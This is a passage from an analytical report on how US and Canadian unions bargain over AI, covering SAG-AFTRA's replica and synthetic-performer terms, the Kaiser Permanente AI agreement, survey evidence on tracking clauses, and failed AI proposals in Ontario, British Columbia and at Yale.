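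The 2023 text let producers alter footage without consent if it stayed "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", or if they were changing an actor's voice and lips to dub her into another language. A producer may also ask for consent to use a replica in the same film as part of the employment contract, and an actor who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

SAG-AFTRA narrowed several of these exceptions in 2026. The source for the changes below is the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

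| Subject | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made without a scan | Replica terms assumed the performer's physical participation | The same protections apply to replicas made from ordinary footage |
| Dubbing into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027 |
| The "as scripted" exception | Did not specify which script | Only a script the performer received by the last day she performed the scene |
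| Replica the producer did not create | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | Consent needed, at least the day rate, and residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Strikes | No specific rule | No use of a replica if it requires consent and the performer could refuse to work |
| Transfer of a replica to another company | No specific rule | The producer stays responsible unless the union approves the new owner, which must accept the same terms |

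Without the transfer rule, a producer could sell a replica to a company that had never signed the actors' agreement and so would not be bound by it. The rule requires either that the original producer remain liable or that the new owner agree in writing to honour the protections, including the right to arbitrate.

Members ratified the agreement on 4 June 2026 with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). Only about 19% of eligible voters took part (Dalton, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026), although the low turnout may simply mean that few people saw a reason to object. In October, members also approved four-year television animation contracts with added AI protections, by 94.5% to 5.05% (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026).

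### Synthetic performers

A synthetic performer is an AI-made character that is not a recognisable copy of anyone, so there is no one to ask for consent. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress" whose publicity alarmed many performers. The 2023 agreement required a producer to notify the union and offer to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any" when it used a synthetic performer in a human role instead of someone it would have hired under the contract. The producer also needed an actor's consent if it created the character by prompting an AI system with her name and a facial feature, such as her eyes, and that feature was recognisable.

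Before the 2026 talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to propose the "Tilly Tax", the industry's nickname for requiring producers who use a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who called this a nonstarter because no studio was yet using synthetic performers and studios dislike writing rules for technology with no track record.

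Instead, the studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and said they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A producer must give notice and bargain on a fixed schedule. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what a human would have earned in the role.

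The agreement does not define "significant additional value", insiders told TheWrap. But it does require the producer to show that a synthetic performer has an advantage over both a live actor and a digital replica, which may matter more. If a stunt is too dangerous for a person, the union can ask why the producer did not use a replica of a stunt performer, who would have had to consent and would have been paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that replicas and synthetic performers can do nearly the same things, so few synthetic performers should meet the requirement.

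A replica can still take work from living actors. The agreement allows replicas to count as human performance for this test, so a studio could cast a dead star's replica with the estate's consent, without having to show that the replica added any value. The estate would receive at least the day rate, but the living actor who might have had the part would receive nothing.

### How a union would find out

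Politico's journalists found the errors in AI summaries by reading their own homepage, but a screenwriter may never learn that AI wrote a draft if the executive who sends it says a junior colleague did. The guild therefore depends heavily on its members' suspicions. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page of advice for members, asks anyone who encounters AI at work to contact the union's research department.

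The guild can also ask each company for a meeting at least twice a year, under confidentiality agreements, to review information about its use of AI and its plans. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, describes the ability to monitor companies' use of AI as an emphasis of the writers' 2026 deal. But the clause doesn't entitle the guild to choose the documents or verify what the company tells it. The guild's right to information under federal labour law, which Article 72 expressly preserves, is probably more useful, although the guild has to know enough to ask the right question.

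The same agreement is much stricter about streaming figures. Under its terms (WGA, 2023), streaming services must report every quarter how many hours viewers spend on each high-budget programme. Up to six people at the guild may see the numbers, and the guild can pay for an outside auditor to check them. If the guild disputes whether a programme drew enough viewers to earn its writers a bonus, a third-party auditor chosen by both sides decides. To protect the company's data, the auditor tells the guild only yes or no. Studios also help to fund audits of residuals. Article 72 has nothing comparable for AI, but an independent auditor could similarly inspect a script's drafting history and report only whether AI had produced any of it.

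Actors have a better chance of recognising a breach once a film comes out, though a background performer may not spot a copy of himself in a crowd. Making a replica from ordinary footage requires no scanning session, so the performer may not know about it during production. The 2026 terms require producers to restrict access to replicas and take reasonable steps to prevent copying. Producers must also have a business reason for requesting a scan, but they need not volunteer it. None of the terms in the talent agents' summary requires producers to keep a log of each use that performers could inspect.

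AI developers are even harder to check because they have signed neither agreement. If a developer trains a model on pirated scripts, neither union has a contractual right to see the training data. The WGA has therefore supported a California bill that would make developers tell copyright owners how they used the owners' material, and it has filed briefs in copyright cases, including the New York Times' suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, urging them to act against AI companies. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so they are often better placed to sue than the writers.

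### Darth Vader and the video game agreement

In May 2025 the online game *Fortnite* added a Darth Vader who could talk with players in an AI copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before, and his estate had agreed to the use. SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of the game's maker, Epic Games. The union accepted that an estate may license a replica. But living actors had voiced Vader in earlier games, and the union complained that the company had used AI to replace its members' work without notifying the union or giving it a chance to bargain.

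The charge relied on the general duty to bargain because consent rules would not have helped the people with a grievance, the impressionists who might otherwise have had the job. Consent rules protect the person whose voice a company copies, and in this case that person's heirs had agreed. A charge is only an accusation for the Board's staff to investigate, and the Board had not ruled on this one by July 2025, when video game performers ratified a new contract.

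That contract, the Interactive Media Agreement, ended a dispute in which performers struck for almost 11 months, mainly over AI. It requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and performers can suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. A year later the film and television agreement gained a similar protection. Smizer and Thomas (2026), in *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, welcomed the arrival of the contract's full text only in late January 2026, about six months after the vote.

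There is less public evidence about the film and television terms. The WGA's advice page, updated on 13 November 2026, lists some of the union's actions on AI. All of them are court briefs, letters, policy submissions or endorsements of bills, and none is an arbitration. Studios may be complying, the union may have settled complaints quietly, or breaches may have gone unnoticed. The weak inspection rights make it hard to tell these explanations apart.

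### Whether the terms set a workable floor

In 2023 SAG-AFTRA told members in *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* that the new protections were a starting point to build on. The 2026 agreement supports that claim. Without another strike, the union closed the dubbing exception, set minimum pay for outside replicas and extended its protections to copies made without a scan. These changes would have been much harder to win if the 2023 contract had not already required consent for replicas.

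For writers, the strongest of the contract's minimum terms is the rule on credit and pay, and the unions' case for it is convincing. An arbitrator can apply the rule without judging whether AI is good or bad for a production, and the contract already sets the pay rates. If the arbitrator found that a studio had passed off an AI draft as human work, they could calculate what the writer was owed.

Their position on training is much weaker. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 clause closely follows the writers' version. A producer that sells performances for training must notify the union and, on request, discuss the licence, including any payment. Notice reveals deals that studios might otherwise keep secret, and a union can use the information in public or at the next negotiation. The unions also kept the right to argue in court that training requires permission. But neither the notice nor this right lets a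 writer or actor keep her work out of a model that her employer has decided to help train.

The disagreement over synthetic performers is about deterrence. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit around its bookings for locations and sound stages. He also argues that "uncertainty is itself a deterrent", because vague wording leaves studios unable to know what an arbitrator will decide. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the process would let the two sides work out rules on real projects and make them more concrete in the next contract.

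A large studio may be less easily deterred than this suggests. It can treat possible damages as a production cost, especially if it could use one synthetic character in a dozen films without facing demands for higher pay. The union also faces uncertainty, since an arbitrator might accept a modest creative benefit as "significant additional value", and other producers could then use the same argument. The 2023 text limited remedies for breaches of its replica and synthetic performer terms to monetary damages, and the 2026 summary also refers to damages when it describes how the union can enforce the new test. Politico's journalists eventually got two products shut down, but an actor who proves that a producer copied her without consent may receive money while the scene stays in the film.

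TheWrap judged that no union could negotiate an outright ban on AI, and the studios refused even the Tilly Tax, which suggests that this is right for now. But an AI start-up that has not signed the actors' agreement can make films with an entirely synthetic cast without notifying SAG-AFTRA. If such films become popular, the studios will have a stronger reason to test the limits of their promises before the agreement expires on 30 June 2030.

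## Kaiser Permanente: health workers' part in choosing AI

Politico's contract entitled journalists to notice of AI tools the company already planned to use. In August 2025 Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit that insures and treats 12.9 million Americans, agreed to involve workers earlier, in some cases before anyone has chosen a tool. It made the agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees, including nurses, technicians and service staff. The agreement gives these workers several places to raise concerns but almost no power to refuse a tool. There is no public evidence yet that the agreement has changed or stopped any tool.

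The fullest account is *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* by Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), who observed the talks. Kochan was not a complete outsider, since the negotiators drew on a framework for involving workers in technology decisions that he had earlier presented to both sides. Kaiser and the Alliance could also review a draft of the report and suggest changes. The report still discusses the agreement's gaps openly and includes the agreement's full text.

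### The argument over when workers come in

Seventeen union and seventeen management representatives met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each. Union members wanted a role from "inception", when managers define a problem and compare ways to solve it. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning, by which time Kaiser would normally have evaluated the product. One manager warned that the word "inception" would invite grievances, because pilots start in many parts of a decentralised organisation and a union could claim that it had joined almost any of them too late.

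The final wording avoids this risk. Under it, employee input "will be incorporated" into the life of a technology, which "may include" identifying problems and designing solutions. Managers also resisted two requests that would have made the promise easier to check. Union members repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI Kaiser already uses, but managers replied that this might not be feasible. Union members also suggested joining Kaiser's existing technology committees, but managers objected that many decisions there were confidential, financial or highly technical. The two sides compromised on a new national task force and a larger role for existing workplace teams.

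### One tool's path through the process

The example here is software that sorts patients' online messages to clinics by urgency. It is invented, because Kochan and colleagues do not follow a real tool through these steps.

The idea might come from a unit-based team, a group of frontline workers, managers and often doctors who work in the same department and meet regularly. Kaiser has more than 3,500 such teams. Suppose one notices that messages about chest pain are waiting behind requests for repeat prescriptions. The agreement provides innovation training for these teams and plans to improve the database that tracks their projects, so that the team could record an idea before anyone sponsors it. But Kaiser's executives could buy the software from a vendor first, and the team might hear of it only later.

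Someone then has to take the team's idea to the task force. The agreement requires the regional or local labour-management councils to assign this work by 1 April 2026. But the negotiators had doubted that the regional councils had time for it, and they never settled which body would link the teams to the task force. Kaiser did not announce that Alliance members had ratified their contracts until 16 April, after the deadline.

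Kaiser's plans to use the software in two or more of its regional markets go to the task force. Plans for a single market go there only if the task force's members agree to review them. The task force has five labour and five management members, who are meant to include senior union leaders and executives with experience in technology. They can discuss the rollout, call in experts and recommend measures such as a three-month trial in two clinics, but they cannot order a trial. *AI and Technology* (2025), the agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, gives the task force no power to approve, delay or reject a tool. It also sets no deadline for Kaiser to present a plan and provides no way to break a five-to-five split.

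Kaiser also promises staff "timely communication" about technology that affects their roles and workflows. It has a firmer duty to inform the union of any new AI used to monitor productivity or performance, such as software that records how quickly each nurse answers messages. It gives this notice "per local practice", so the timing and form may vary from one local union to another.

Once the software is running, staff should have "the ability to intervene, as appropriate". Managers had argued that the law already makes licensed clinicians responsible for their decisions. Union members wanted the same respect for the judgement of workers without licences, so the text protects "professional practice" as well as clinical judgement. The text does not settle whether a clerk may move a message up the queue when the software has ranked it low.

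If the software reduces the amount of work for clerks, the clerks would rely on an older deal, the Employment Income Security Agreement, which protects workers against layoffs during restructuring or technological change. Kochan and colleagues think it was especially helpful when Kaiser introduced electronic medical records. To learn new skills, the clerks could use a joint training fund that the unions won in earlier bargaining, although some negotiators thought it was too slow for people whose jobs change quickly. The task force can point out training needs, but other departments write the training plans.

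Suppose nurses find that the software marks some descriptions of heart attacks as routine. They can report this to their team, and their union can raise it at the task force. If Kaiser keeps the software as it is, the union can bargain locally over its effects, which the agreement expressly preserves as an option, or file a grievance if it can identify a promise Kaiser has broken. The AI terms do not entitle the union to have the software switched off in the meantime.

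### What a union could enforce

| Subject | What the text provides | Prospects in a grievance |
|---|---|---|
| AI that monitors productivity or performance | Kaiser "will inform the union, per local practice" | Good: the local contract's dispute process applies |
| Setting up the task force | The parties "will establish" it within 120 days of ratification | Fairly good: the duty and the deadline are clear |
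| Layoffs caused by new technology | Refers to the existing job security agreement | Depends on that agreement |
| Human judgement | People can intervene "as appropriate" | Poor: there is no test of what is appropriate |
| Employee input | Input that "may include" problem identification and design | Poor: Kaiser could point to input at another stage |
| Task force recommendations | The task force discusses and recommends | None: Kaiser need not follow them |
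| Bias, transparency and accountability | Calls these principles "essential" | Poor: no measurable duty |

The assessments in the third column are based on the terms' wording, since no arbitrator is known to have ruled on any of them. They are broadly consistent with Kochan and colleagues' finding that the agreement's preamble, where the principles appear, "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails".

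The breakdown of national bargaining may have strengthened the AI terms a little. The two sides wrote them for a national agreement, but in February 2026, after strikes and months of deadlock over pay, Kaiser stopped negotiating nationally and dealt with each local union separately. The parties then attached the AI text to every local contract. OFNHP, an Alliance union in Oregon, told its members that putting national terms into local agreements gave it stronger enforcement through grievances (OFNHP, 2026). If the same is true of the AI text, a local union could take more of it to arbitration than just the monitoring clause. But an arbitrator would still need a specific duty to apply, and most of the text contains none.

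The shared AI text guarantees less than some union publicity suggests. UNAC/UHCP's *Contracts & Bargaining*, a page from an Alliance union of nurses and other clinicians, lists "Critical AI Protections" and describes language ensuring that AI "does not come at the expense of the skilled professionals who deliver care". The shared text contains no such guarantee, so any protection that strong would have to come from the job security agreement or a local term.

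UNAC/UHCP's contracts run until 30 September 2029, according to Piedmont Exedra's *After multiple strikes, Kaiser workers ratify new contract, ending labor dispute*. The task force is less secure than these contract terms, because it depends on cooperation between parties who have just been through what Kochan and colleagues call the most bitter breakdown in the partnership's 29 years. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) announced the ratification of 52 agreements on 16 April, so the 120-day deadline for setting up the task force passed by about mid-August. The parties also promised to meet within 90 days of ratification to discuss how to "reconstitute" the partnership.

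### Unions that went on strike for firmer limits

Other health unions have sought limits on AI through strikes, with mixed results. Almost 15,000 New York City nurses went on strike in early 2026 over AI, staffing, health benefits and workplace violence. The resulting three-year contracts included AI safeguards for the first time. Fortune (2026) described the terms at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals as "safeguards on the use of artificial intelligence", and Good Morning America described safeguards "for employees against artificial intelligence". Neither description makes clear whether a hospital must give notice, keep a nurse in charge of a decision or avoid replacing her. Without the clause itself, readers cannot tell whether the nurses won more than the Alliance did. Prism's *NYC nurses strike sees wins, but some nurses say contracts fall short* reported that some nurses thought the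 contracts did not go far enough in a few key areas.

The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), which is outside the Alliance, represents about 2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals in Northern California. They struck for a day on 18 March 2026 over fears that Kaiser was replacing therapists with AI, and more than 23,000 nurses joined them (Insurance Journal, 2026). Kaiser called the claim false. *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) gives one reason for the fear. A clinician who assesses incoming psychiatric patients at Kaiser's Walnut Creek centre had seen her team shrink from nine people to three in just over three years, while automated tools took over some of the work. This does not prove the tools caused the cuts, but a therapist could reasonably want a contract term covering that possibility.

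NUHW proposed a new contract article on technology, which Kaiser resisted. In an April message to staff, *Bargaining continues with key proposals on the table* (2026), Kaiser Permanente argued that it was "simply not prudent or productive to include restrictive contract language" when laws, technology and patients' expectations keep changing. In June Kaiser offered a committee of managers, clinicians and union representatives to give "input and recommendations" on AI in mental health care, and compared it to the committees it had negotiated with its partnership unions. According to Kaiser Permanente (2026), NUHW rejected the offer outright.

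Holding out cost the therapists money. By 10 August they had gone more than ten months without a new contract, and Kaiser would not backdate its offer of 17.5% over four years. Alliance members had already ratified 21.5%. Just before mediation, Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) repeated the company's committee offer and quoted the MIT researchers' description of the Alliance deal as a "landmark agreement". Kaiser was using the Alliance's agreement to argue that a committee should satisfy a union that wanted a restriction.

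The California Nurses Association, also outside the Alliance, began contract talks in July for 25,000 Kaiser nurses, about 1,000 of whom work in call centres. *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (The Markup, 2026) quotes current and former nurses as saying that managers routinely criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes and that AI systems had rated their empathy and tone of voice. Kaiser said that it did not use average call times to assess performance and that people oversaw its tools. *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns* (Vinasco, 2026) reports that the nurses called pickets across California for 1 September over AI and short staffing.

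If Kaiser introduced similar software for Alliance members, the Alliance's firmest AI term would require it to inform their union. The union could then bargain over the effects or raise the matter at the task force, but the term would not forbid Kaiser from scoring a nurse's tone or using the score against her.

### Does partnership find problems or absorb dissent?

Critics have long objected that labour-management partnerships weaken dissent. Union leaders who help plan a rollout may come to feel responsible for its success, and a complaint that might have led to a grievance can end up on the agenda of the next meeting instead. Kochan and colleagues argue that involving workers early brings problems to light sooner, before the employer has paid for a failure.

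The talks gave their argument some support. Union members described tools that Kaiser had bought before asking frontline staff, and others that were finished without the advice staff had given. The managers present, few of whom worked in clinical operations, found these stories useful and sometimes surprising. Kaiser evidently lacked information that its nurses and clerks had. These past failures show why workers should be involved early, but not that a task force without decision-making power will get them involved early.

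The same report contains evidence for the objection. The negotiators drew most of the preamble from a list of union interests that they could not fit into the terms on the task force and teams. Concerns about AI in hiring and discipline became subjects that the task force "may" discuss. The task force's expected outcomes include "accelerated" implementation of AI, but not a decision to abandon a tool. One of its jobs is to support communications about the value of partnering on technology.

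Union representatives also told managers that staff would be more open to AI if leaders they knew personally could reassure them. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, published in September 2026, lists this first among its lessons. Such reassurance helps patients and staff if the tool is sound, but it may discourage the people best placed to notice a fault from speaking up if the tool is faulty.

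The Alliance's unions have continued to rally and strike despite their partnership with Kaiser. Members in Honolulu rallied for AI job protections in August 2025 (*Kaiser Permanente workers rally for AI job protections*, Becker's Hospital Review), days before negotiators finished the AI text. Alliance unions struck for five days that October, and UNAC/UHCP struck for four weeks in early 2026. Those strikes were over pay and other economic terms, after the AI text had been settled.

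The claim that this partnership will catch problems earlier is plausible but has not yet been tested. Kaiser's project database could help to test it. If the database records ideas that stalled as well as those that succeeded, it could show whether warnings from staff led to changes before a launch. The task force must also find ways to assess how well the agreement works, and may invite academics to help, but it has no duty to publish the results.

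### Patients have no seat

The agreement repeatedly names better patient care as its purpose, but it gives patients no rights. They have no seat on the task force, and Kaiser promises notice to its workforce and unions, not to patients. If the software ranked a patient's urgent message last, she could not file a grievance, and a court would probably regard her as an incidental beneficiary, like the jobseekers in *Martinez*. Kaiser's AI principles call for patient awareness and consent "whenever possible", but these are company policy, which Kaiser can change without asking patients.

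Unions can sometimes act in patients' interests, and NUHW has done so through the law. According to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), the union complained to California regulators that Kaiser was breaking state law by using an algorithm to screen mental health patients and recommend care without clinician oversight. NUHW did not need an AI clause to file the complaint, and any ruling could apply to patients regardless of who treats them.

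San Francisco has another kind of leverage because Kaiser is the largest health insurer for its city employees, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*. *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI* (Gokhale, 2026) reported in September that, after a hearing, the city's Board of Supervisors adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit AI in mental health care. Kaiser does not have to comply. The city could press harder by asking for binding AI terms when it next negotiates its employees' health coverage.

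## How common union AI clauses are and what they change

Most American workers have no union to negotiate an AI clause for them. Unions represented 16.5 million people in 2025, or 11.2% of US wage and salary workers, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Workers’ resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*. The share was 36.4% in the public sector and 6.8% in the private sector. These figures count everyone covered by a collective agreement, while union members alone made up 10.0% of workers.

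Coverage also varies by occupation. Unions represent about 36% of workers in education, training and libraries, but only 4.4% of those in computer occupations and 1.1% of those in finance, Axios reported. Programmers and bank staff, whose work AI is changing quickly, therefore rarely have a contract that could limit it. Lack of interest explains only part of the low coverage, since 43% of nonunion workers in survey data that the Economic Policy Institute cites said they would vote for a union.

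### Why the clause counts give no percentage

Nobody knows what share of American union contracts mention AI. The largest collection, the UC Berkeley Labor Center's searchable inventory, contains technology provisions from over 175 agreements. Kresge (2025) compiled it in *Negotiating Tech* from a review of more than 500 contracts.

The inventory is a set of examples compiled to show unions the range of approaches others have taken. Because it is not a random sample of American contracts, dividing one number by the other, which gives about a third, does not show how common such terms are nationally. To estimate a national rate, a researcher would have to draw contracts at random from a full list and read each one. The inventory also covers workplace technology in general, including long-standing provisions that predate today's AI. It counts agreements rather than people, so a contract for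 60 journalists adds as much to the total as one for 60,000 nurses.

The NewsGuild's count of 85 to 90 contracts with AI terms has a similar limit. It covers one union, and without the total number of NewsGuild contracts, it doesn't show what share have AI terms. MediaPost's *Fair AI* reported an earlier NewsGuild count of just over two dozen, so the number has grown.

### What union members say is in their contracts

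*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) instead uses a survey of workers. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. It asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, their contract required the employer to do any of six things when it used electronic monitoring or automated tools to track workers. Such tools include cameras that check whether truck drivers are watching the road and software that rates a call-centre worker's tone. The question did not cover other AI clauses, such as bans on AI layoffs or rules on digital replicas.

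About 38% of members reported at least one of the six requirements, and another 42% did not know whether their contract had any. Notice was the most common, reported by 23%. If these reports were accurate, about 4% of all American workers were union members with at least one of the requirements in their contract. Even if everyone who was unsure also had one, the figure would be only about 8%.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which published the survey, breaks down the answers by the year of the last contract negotiation. The breakdown covers only the 985 members who remembered that negotiation, so its totals differ slightly from those for the full sample.

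| What the employer must do | 2021 or earlier | 2022 | 2023 | 2024–25 | All 985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the six below | 51.5% | 22.7% | 30.8% | 36.0% | 34.7% |
| Give notice before using a new tool | 30.1% | 12.4% | 19.5% | 21.4% | 20.6% |
| Explain how it will use the data | 25.1% | 10.8% | 12.6% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| Let workers dispute decisions based on the data | 21.2% | 10.9% | 13.1% | 19.6% | 16.6% |
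| Limit the data it collects | 17.3% | 11.6% | 14.3% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Give workers access to the data | 17.3% | 9.8% | 11.2% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| Let workers correct the data | 16.8% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 14.0% | 11.9% |

Reported protections rose steadily in contracts negotiated from 2022 onwards, as one might expect, but they were also high in the oldest contracts, which is harder to explain. Members may have had longer to learn what those contracts say, but Hertel-Fernandez doubts that this fully explains the figures, because the pattern differs between kinds of provision. Some members may also have been thinking of older, general clauses on new technology. Only 158 people had the oldest contracts, and nobody checked their answers against the contracts.

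Hertel-Fernandez compared nine industries with an earlier survey and found that, if anything, workers reported more tracking in industries where fewer union members reported contract terms on tracking. High union coverage does not guarantee such terms. Teachers are among the most unionised workers in the country, yet only 18% of respondents in the National Education Association and 21% in the AFT reported any, compared with 55% in the Service Employees International Union.

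### Do the clauses give workers more say?

The survey also asked members to rate their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. About half agreed that they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs, and 38% agreed that they had meaningful input into how technology was used.

Members who reported a contract provision scored 0.76 points higher on understanding and 1.03 points higher on input than other members. After adjusting for demographics, sector and union, Hertel-Fernandez found smaller gaps of 0.55 and 0.75 points, which are still large on a five-point scale. Duties to give notice, explain the use of data and let workers correct it were associated with greater understanding and a greater sense of influence. Limits on data collection were associated with neither, though they could protect workers who never notice them.

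These correlations do not show that the clauses caused the difference. For example, two nurses at one hospital could work under the same contract, which requires notice of new tracking software. One goes to union meetings and knows about both the clause and the software, while her colleague knows about neither. In the survey, the first nurse would appear to have a clause and understand the technology, and her colleague would appear to have no clause and not understand it. The clause would seem to improve understanding even if it had no effect.

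This problem is probably serious here. Only about 950 members gave a definite answer about their contract, but the regressions include up to 1,466 people, so the comparison group must contain many who did not know what their contract said. Those members may well also know less about workplace technology.

Well-organised unions could also produce the same pattern. Members whose union had prepared to strike, or had invited them to bargaining sessions, were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a provision. Such a union might win a clause and separately keep its members informed and give them a voice. Adjusting for the national union does not remove differences between its local branches. The cause could also run the other way, if employers that already consult their staff find it easy to promise consultation in writing.

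Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that his design cannot establish cause. His conclusion that bargaining "can be effective at increasing workers' knowledge and control" is plausible but needs stronger evidence. Checking the contracts themselves and surveying the same workers before and after a clause took effect would test it better.

A dispute at the New York Times is more direct evidence that clauses give unions something to enforce. *New York Times accused of deploying AI surveillance on tech staff* (Flood, 2026) reports that the NewsGuild of New York filed two grievances and an unfair labour practice charge against the company in May 2026. The NewsGuild accused the company of using AI to monitor unionised technology workers in breach of their contract and without notifying the union. The charge relies on labour law, but the union could file the grievances only because it had a contract.

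### Ontario and British Columbia: unions that asked and failed

Many unions ask for AI terms and do not get them. In Ontario, the public service union OPSEU wanted hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. An arbitration board refused the request on 17 August 2026, according to the Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The decision affected 14,000 health workers, such as allied and paramedical staff, at 57 hospitals.

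The process was interest arbitration, in which arbitrators write the disputed terms of a new contract. Ontario uses it for hospitals because their staff cannot legally strike. In the Politico case, the arbitrator instead interpreted a contract the parties had already signed.

The board decided that the agreement's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI. This helps OPSEU somewhat, since it can quote the board if a hospital later claims that an AI tool is not a technological change. But the union had asked for notice at the planning stage. If the existing article applies only once a change significantly affects staff, a hospital could test AI note-taking software on a ward without telling the union. The new agreement expires in March 2027, so OPSEU can soon try again.

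Interest arbitrators generally try to reproduce the deal the parties would have reached on their own. Refusals to agree to AI clauses in other negotiations can therefore hurt unions such as OPSEU, because arbitrators then have fewer negotiated clauses to copy.

Such refusals seem to be common in British Columbia. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) quotes Crystal Braunwarth, co-chair of the provincial labour federation's AI committee, as saying that employers had been "just flat out refusing to bargain AI language". She said unions had met the same response in talks for longshore workers, health workers and teachers. A representative of the province's teachers' union said the teachers' employer would not even discuss setting up an AI committee.

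Events at the British Columbia Institute of Technology (BCIT) were less dramatic. A faculty union with 1,800 members made three proposals in talks that began in October 2025:

- The contract's language on technological change should mention AI and include principles to prevent harm to employees.
- A joint committee should discuss the technology.
- BCIT should disclose any AI surveillance or tracking tools, and a human should review hiring and disciplinary decisions made by AI.

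BCIT rejected all of the union's AI proposals. The union's president, Colin Jones, said that AI was not a top priority in that round and that the union did not want to hold up a settlement over it. In May 2026, the two sides ratified a contract without AI terms. Many AI proposals probably fail this way, because unions have limited bargaining power and most members need a pay rise sooner than they need rules about AI.

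Other employers agree to part of what a union wants. Kaste (2026) reported in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* that The Seattle Times had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. Its journalists still picketed on 30 September because the union said those promises left copy editors and photographers unprotected.

### Would a clause freeze the technology?

BCIT argued that AI changes too fast for a collective agreement. Chris Hudson, the vice-president responsible for staff, said the pace made it "impractical for employers and unions to agree on what the language should be". Kaiser used a similar argument against its therapists' proposals. The newspaper owner Lee Enterprises has sought "flexibility" and refused to promise its reporters protection against misuse of AI, according to the union's account in The Daily Chronicle's *Longview NewsGuild*.

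The employers have a point, because a contract may last three or four years and a list of approved or forbidden tools could be out of date within months. A very broad definition might require an employer to give notice every time an ordinary program gained an AI feature. Notice periods also delay adoption, which matters if a rival can adopt the same tool at once.

Unions reply that they can write clauses that last. The agreement of IATSE Local 891, which represents about 10,000 film workers and artists in British Columbia and the Yukon, defines terms such as machine learning and generative AI. Employers must consult the union before deploying an AI tool, and workers are not liable if a tool they were asked to use breaks copyright law. Some of the wording comes from contracts that other IATSE locals signed in 2023. Braunwarth, who also works for Local 891, told Phan Nay that the language "holds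 up, but it definitely needs a revamp". She is not impartial, but her description fits most contract terms as they age, and the parties can revise them at each renewal.

Many NewsGuild contracts create joint union-management committees to deal with change, according to the NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. Rules about how an employer uses AI can also cover later products. Politico's human oversight rule, for instance, applied to a tool the company launched the following year.

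The claim that clauses freeze technology is convincing against fixed lists of tools, but weak against much of what these unions requested. A committee like the one British Columbia's teachers wanted would not freeze anything. BCIT could disclose its tracking software and have a person review a dismissal no matter how quickly AI improved. It already has an AI council of institute leaders to guide responsible adoption. If BCIT can make rules for AI internally, the pace of change cannot be its only reason for keeping them out of a contract, which would stop it from changing those rules on its own.

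The Ontario ruling also weakens the argument. The board thought that general wording about technological change already covered AI, so an agreement can regulate new systems without predicting each one. But employers can resist the AI clauses unions want by arguing either that the technology is too new to describe or that existing wording already covers it.

### Yale: a dispute over involving staff

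Local 34-UNITE HERE represents 3,933 clerical and technical workers at Yale University. In *Artificial University*, the union alleges that Yale rushed to adopt AI and so "violated a legal duty to involve clerical and technical workers" in the rollout. Yale committed $150 million to its AI programme in 2024 and launched Clarity, its own generative AI service.

The union's evidence is mostly about what happened after the tools were introduced. In March 2025, 719 of the 2,455 members who responded to its survey (29%) said their department used AI or automation. Dana Greene, an administrator in the School of Public Health, described a compulsory AI training session in October 2025. She said that at about every second team meeting after that, her manager encouraged staff to use AI, and that the manager told her to ask Clarity about travel rules first.

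A fundraising worker who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation said that by April 2025 using AI had become "a mandatory and non-negotiable part of my job". Tamera Sternberger, another fundraiser, used to spend weeks drafting and revising emails to donors. She said managers now produce almost all of that writing with AI, while she organises logistics for student events.

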